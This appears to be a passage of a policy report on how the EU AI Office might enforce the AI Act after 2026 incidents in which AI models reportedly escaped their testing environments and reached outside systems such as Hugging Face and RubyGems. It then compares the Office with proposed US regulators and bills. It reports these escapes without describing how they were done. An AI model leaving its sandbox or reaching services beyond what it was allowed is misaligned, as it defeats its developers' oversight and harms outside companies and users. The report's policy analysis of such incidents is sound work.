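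On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. The reported preparations do not cover Google, which had also disclosed, in September, that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

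### Does the Act cover models in testing?

Article 2(8) will complicate any case over these incidents because it exempts research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this plainly covers what happened. He told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

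He seems to be right on the Act's wording. The Act treats making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which hardly describes an escape. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that seems to help the Commission little. The Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial much better than an accident.

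An unnamed Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a lab. The comparison is a good argument for regulating such tests, but it does not show that the Act regulates them, because the exemption depends on whether a company has released the model, not on who is harmed by the test.

 

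In a second and probably better argument, the Commission told Soares that providers' duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of the main training run until the company retires it. On this reading, a company that later releases the model it was testing is responsible for how it handled the model before release. This is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce in the testing phase, and it does not cover a model that never goes on sale.

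Bloomberg's sources describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could make that case without relying on the test itself. Both companies already sell advanced models in the EU, and they must assess the risk of losing control of those models and keep them secure. An escape in the lab is evidence of how well a company does this. Pandit similarly suggests checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code, including the promise to reassess risks after a serious incident. The Commission would still have to find a failing that affected a released model.

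The Office could also act against a provider for failing to report an incident. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. A missing report is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, though OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers this incident too.

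The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three incidents came to light in July, when the companies' duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A company would surely contest a fine for what it did before that power took effect on 2 August. A fine for failings that continued after that date would be easier to defend.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing. The limits of the exemption also matter to academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that those who publish code and models alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may be liable under the Act despite its commitment not to interfere with science.

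### Acting early or talking first

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces against the largest companies. The DSA's rules for very large platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. If it opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved at about the same speed as it did under the DSA.

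DSA enforcement started quickly, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came only in December 2025. Christoph thinks the early cases still made platforms take the law more seriously. But the DSA team was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases, and the DSA allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the ceiling for model providers.

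The DSA cannot easily fill the gap over testing. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA, but it does not regulate how companies build or train models, according to Uuk's summary of an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface.

Christoph gives the main reason for moving early, which is that companies will judge from the first few months whether the Code is a serious set of rules, and will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances. Uuk calls the information requests a necessary first step that is not enough on its own. The scientific panel's warnings in October support this. Euronews reported that the experts told Virkkunen that leading labs had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported. If so, the Office cannot rely on companies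 to tell it when something goes wrong.

The Commission has so far preferred to talk. Mätzler describes its approach before August as very cooperative, and the first requests left out some companies it was already in close contact with. This approach makes sense because dialogue can produce binding commitments without years in court, and because every other provider would take note if the Commission lost its first case over the research exemption. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns against "headline-driven" enforcement that focuses entirely on cyberattacks and loss of control and neglects fundamental rights.

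The Commission does not have to choose between the two. It could open proceedings over the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell, and use the pressure to obtain binding commitments on how the companies contain models during tests. A company may agree to more than the Commission could order, so this might be the quickest way to get safer testing while the dispute over Article 2(8) continues.

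## How does the Office compare with the AI agencies proposed in the United States?

The AI Office supervises models but does not license them, so a company can release a model without permission, and the Commission can intervene if something looks wrong. The first well-known American proposals would have required permission before release, but none has become law. Most of the later bills resemble the EU's arrangement in that they would put the new regulator inside a government department.

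### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. By May 2025 he had turned against the idea, and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

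Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman testify in 2023. That September, they published a short framework, which remained an outline, for an independent oversight body. The body would license, and could audit, companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

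The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* was much more detailed. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce to review models before deployment. The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and were either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or cyber operations. Biological models such as ESM3 meet the second condition, but ESM3 used far too little computing power to meet the first.

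The bill would have let the head of the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, and required at least eight other agencies each to lend it an employee for a year or more. Freedom over pay would have helped with the problem that slowed hiring in Brussels. The office's remit would have been narrower than the EU's. It would have overseen chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, whereas the EU's Code also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation.

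In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that deployed a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would fall short of a licensing system because models would not have to pass the tests. This bill has not become law either.

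### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, October 2026) described the FRONTIER Act as the main AI safety bill before Congress. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two committees that day.

The bill would empower a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to report serious incidents and publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The top tier starts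 at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that this tier covers about five companies.

Each of those five would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that continuously checks the developer's safety work. The Under Secretary would license these bodies. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, although they would still depend on a few clients.

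The bill also defines how much risk is acceptable, while the EU's Code leaves that to the company. Under the bill, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. But a developer that expects its model to cure cancer could use this test to justify a great deal of risk.

If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model assists with weapons, commits crimes without supervision or escapes control.

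The table compares the AI Office with this July text and the 2025 bill.

| | AI Office | Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Part of a Commission department | Programme in the Department of Energy | Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce |
| Before or after release | Supervision after release | Testing is a condition of release, passing is not | Supervision, with emergency orders at any stage |
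| Models covered | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations, with duties rising with company size |
| Who can block a model | The Commission | No one on the basis of test results alone | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
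| Staff and money | Commission staff and EU programme funds | Department of Energy | Department of Commerce, while companies hire their own auditors and verifiers |

The American fines grow with time and the European ones with turnover. A company that defied a FRONTIER emergency order for the full 90 days could owe, for one violation:

90 × $10 million = $900 million

A hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion would face a maximum EU fine of $1.5 billion. Penalties under the American emergency order would reach that amount after 150 days, while the ordinary FRONTIER penalty of $1 million a day would take more than four years. For the largest companies, the EU's fine is therefore the bigger threat except in an emergency.

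According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had yet to release the full text. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Two further proposals followed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government testers inside AI companies to examine models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

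Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups had asked Senate leaders for binding standards that companies do not write themselves, and SAFE goes furthest towards meeting that request. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months, although emergency powers would start almost immediately. One of its sponsors, Don Beyer, was still asking experts for comments on the text in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

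### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own bill among congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The bill defines catastrophe much as the FRONTIER Act does, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The main difference is that under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary issues an order, which the developer can challenge, while under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would first have to convince a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. No other agency could suspend a model under the draft.

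Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects that this would lead them to compete by offering the least demanding audits.

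Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but finds it unpersuasive. Cimino also promised to rewrite the clause overriding state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

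The draft involves a judge to protect developers from a hostile government. There is a decent argument for this, since the administration had already used its powers against Anthropic that summer, but it also slows down a government that is right about the danger. FRONTIER instead gives the developer an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and then access to the courts. That seems better when the risk is supposed to be imminent.

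### What Washington does without a new law

The federal government already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It can test models when developers agree, and write guidance and voluntary standards. It has no power of its own to demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release, so it is closer to the UK's AI Security Institute than to the AI Office.

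CAISI also lacks a firm legal basis. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put it into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would turn it into a regulator with powers the AI Office lacks. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI development.

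On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know everything the auditors should check. Like the EU's Code, the Accord is voluntary. But a company that leaves the Code still has duties under the AI Act, while the United States has no equivalent federal law to fall back on if a company leaves the Accord.

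The administration has nonetheless controlled releases. An executive order of 2 June said that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing that no statute authorises. In August, senators asked the administration which agencies were responsible for the decisions, which laws it was relying on and what CAISI's role was (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*,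 2026).

### Licensing or supervision after release?

Licensing makes most sense where harm could begin on the day of release and can't be undone. If a company publishes the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens, a later order to withdraw it will not retrieve the copies. Licensing also gives the company more reason to produce good evidence, because weak evidence keeps the model off the market instead of leaving the regulator to pursue the company after release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a memo from a centrist think tank, proposes that CAISI or licensed private verifiers screen models before release.

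One argument for supervising models after release is that pre-release tests can show little. Users find abilities and flaws that testers missed, and a regulator that watches real use can respond to them. Licensing also takes a lot of skilled staff. With tens of models crossing the EU's compute threshold, a licensing body the size of the Office's safety unit would have to delay releases or approve them on weak evidence. Altman's fear of falling behind competitors matters too, though the one recent American case suggests that the delay need not be long. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and news of its approval came 12 days later. This short delay mattered less than the fact that outsiders could not see what standard the model had met.

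Requiring a licence for release probably would not have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, because the models escaped during testing. Whether the law covers a company's internal work matters more for that problem. SAFE would require testing before internal use, and FRONTIER's emergency orders cover development itself, but the Commission may have to argue that the AI Act's exemption for research does not apply.

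The Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the market in an emergency, which partly narrows the gap between supervision and licensing. These measures have the advantage of a lower harm threshold than FRONTIER's, but they require evidence of a breach. FRONTIER does not, so under it the Secretary could stop a dangerous model even if the company had followed every rule. Before launch, interim measures could work against a model whose danger a whistleblower or an earlier incident has already exposed. They are much less useful when the danger appears only in the company's test results, because the Office may not receive those until launch day. If companies had to send the report a few weeks earlier, the Office could catch some of these cases without having to approve every model.

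### A separate agency or a government department?

A regulator inside the Commission is exposed to the Commission's other interests, above all trade. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Commission had delayed fining Google over its advertising business after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. Days later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. American pressure appears to have delayed the decision without stopping it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies now under scrutiny, are also American, and the Commission could quietly postpone opening proceedings against them.

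American officials have also cited EU law as a warning. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and complained that European digital rules burden American firms. He objected to the rules themselves, so having a separate agency enforce them probably would not have satisfied him.

The US proposals also raise concerns about political independence. The Center for American Progress accepts that the export controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but notes that the Defense Department was in a legal dispute with the company at the time. It worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company while approving its competitor. The three leading bills would all place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. FRONTIER's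 Under Secretary would be especially dependent because the Commerce Secretary would appoint them. Romney's bill would have had the president nominate the head of its office, subject to Senate confirmation.

The strongest argument for a Commission department over a separate agency is its ability to act. The Commission could set up the AI Office by its own decision, without waiting for the AI Act to enter into force. EU case law since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 also restricts how much discretion the EU can give a separate agency. Agencies can still have precisely defined powers. For example, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, fines credit-rating firms. But a new AI agency with broad discretion to withdraw models would have invited a legal challenge. A department is also more clearly accountable, because Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, while voters have little influence over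 an agency that regulates badly.

Formal independence may also protect an agency less than it appears to. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although by law a president could remove them only for cause. An independent agency could also come to depend on the few companies that supply its technical knowledge and many of its recruits.

Congress could reduce the risk of abuse without a separate agency. FRONTIER orders would expire, include reasons, go to Congress and be subject to court review. The export controls of June 2026 came with far less public explanation. These safeguards help against a government that does too much, but they do little about one that holds back for the sake of a trade deal, because courts have nothing to review if nobody opens a case. Holding back is the EU's more likely problem, and the one a separate agency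 would help with most. A simpler remedy would be to make the Commission publish its reasons whenever it takes no action on a qualified alert from the scientific panel.
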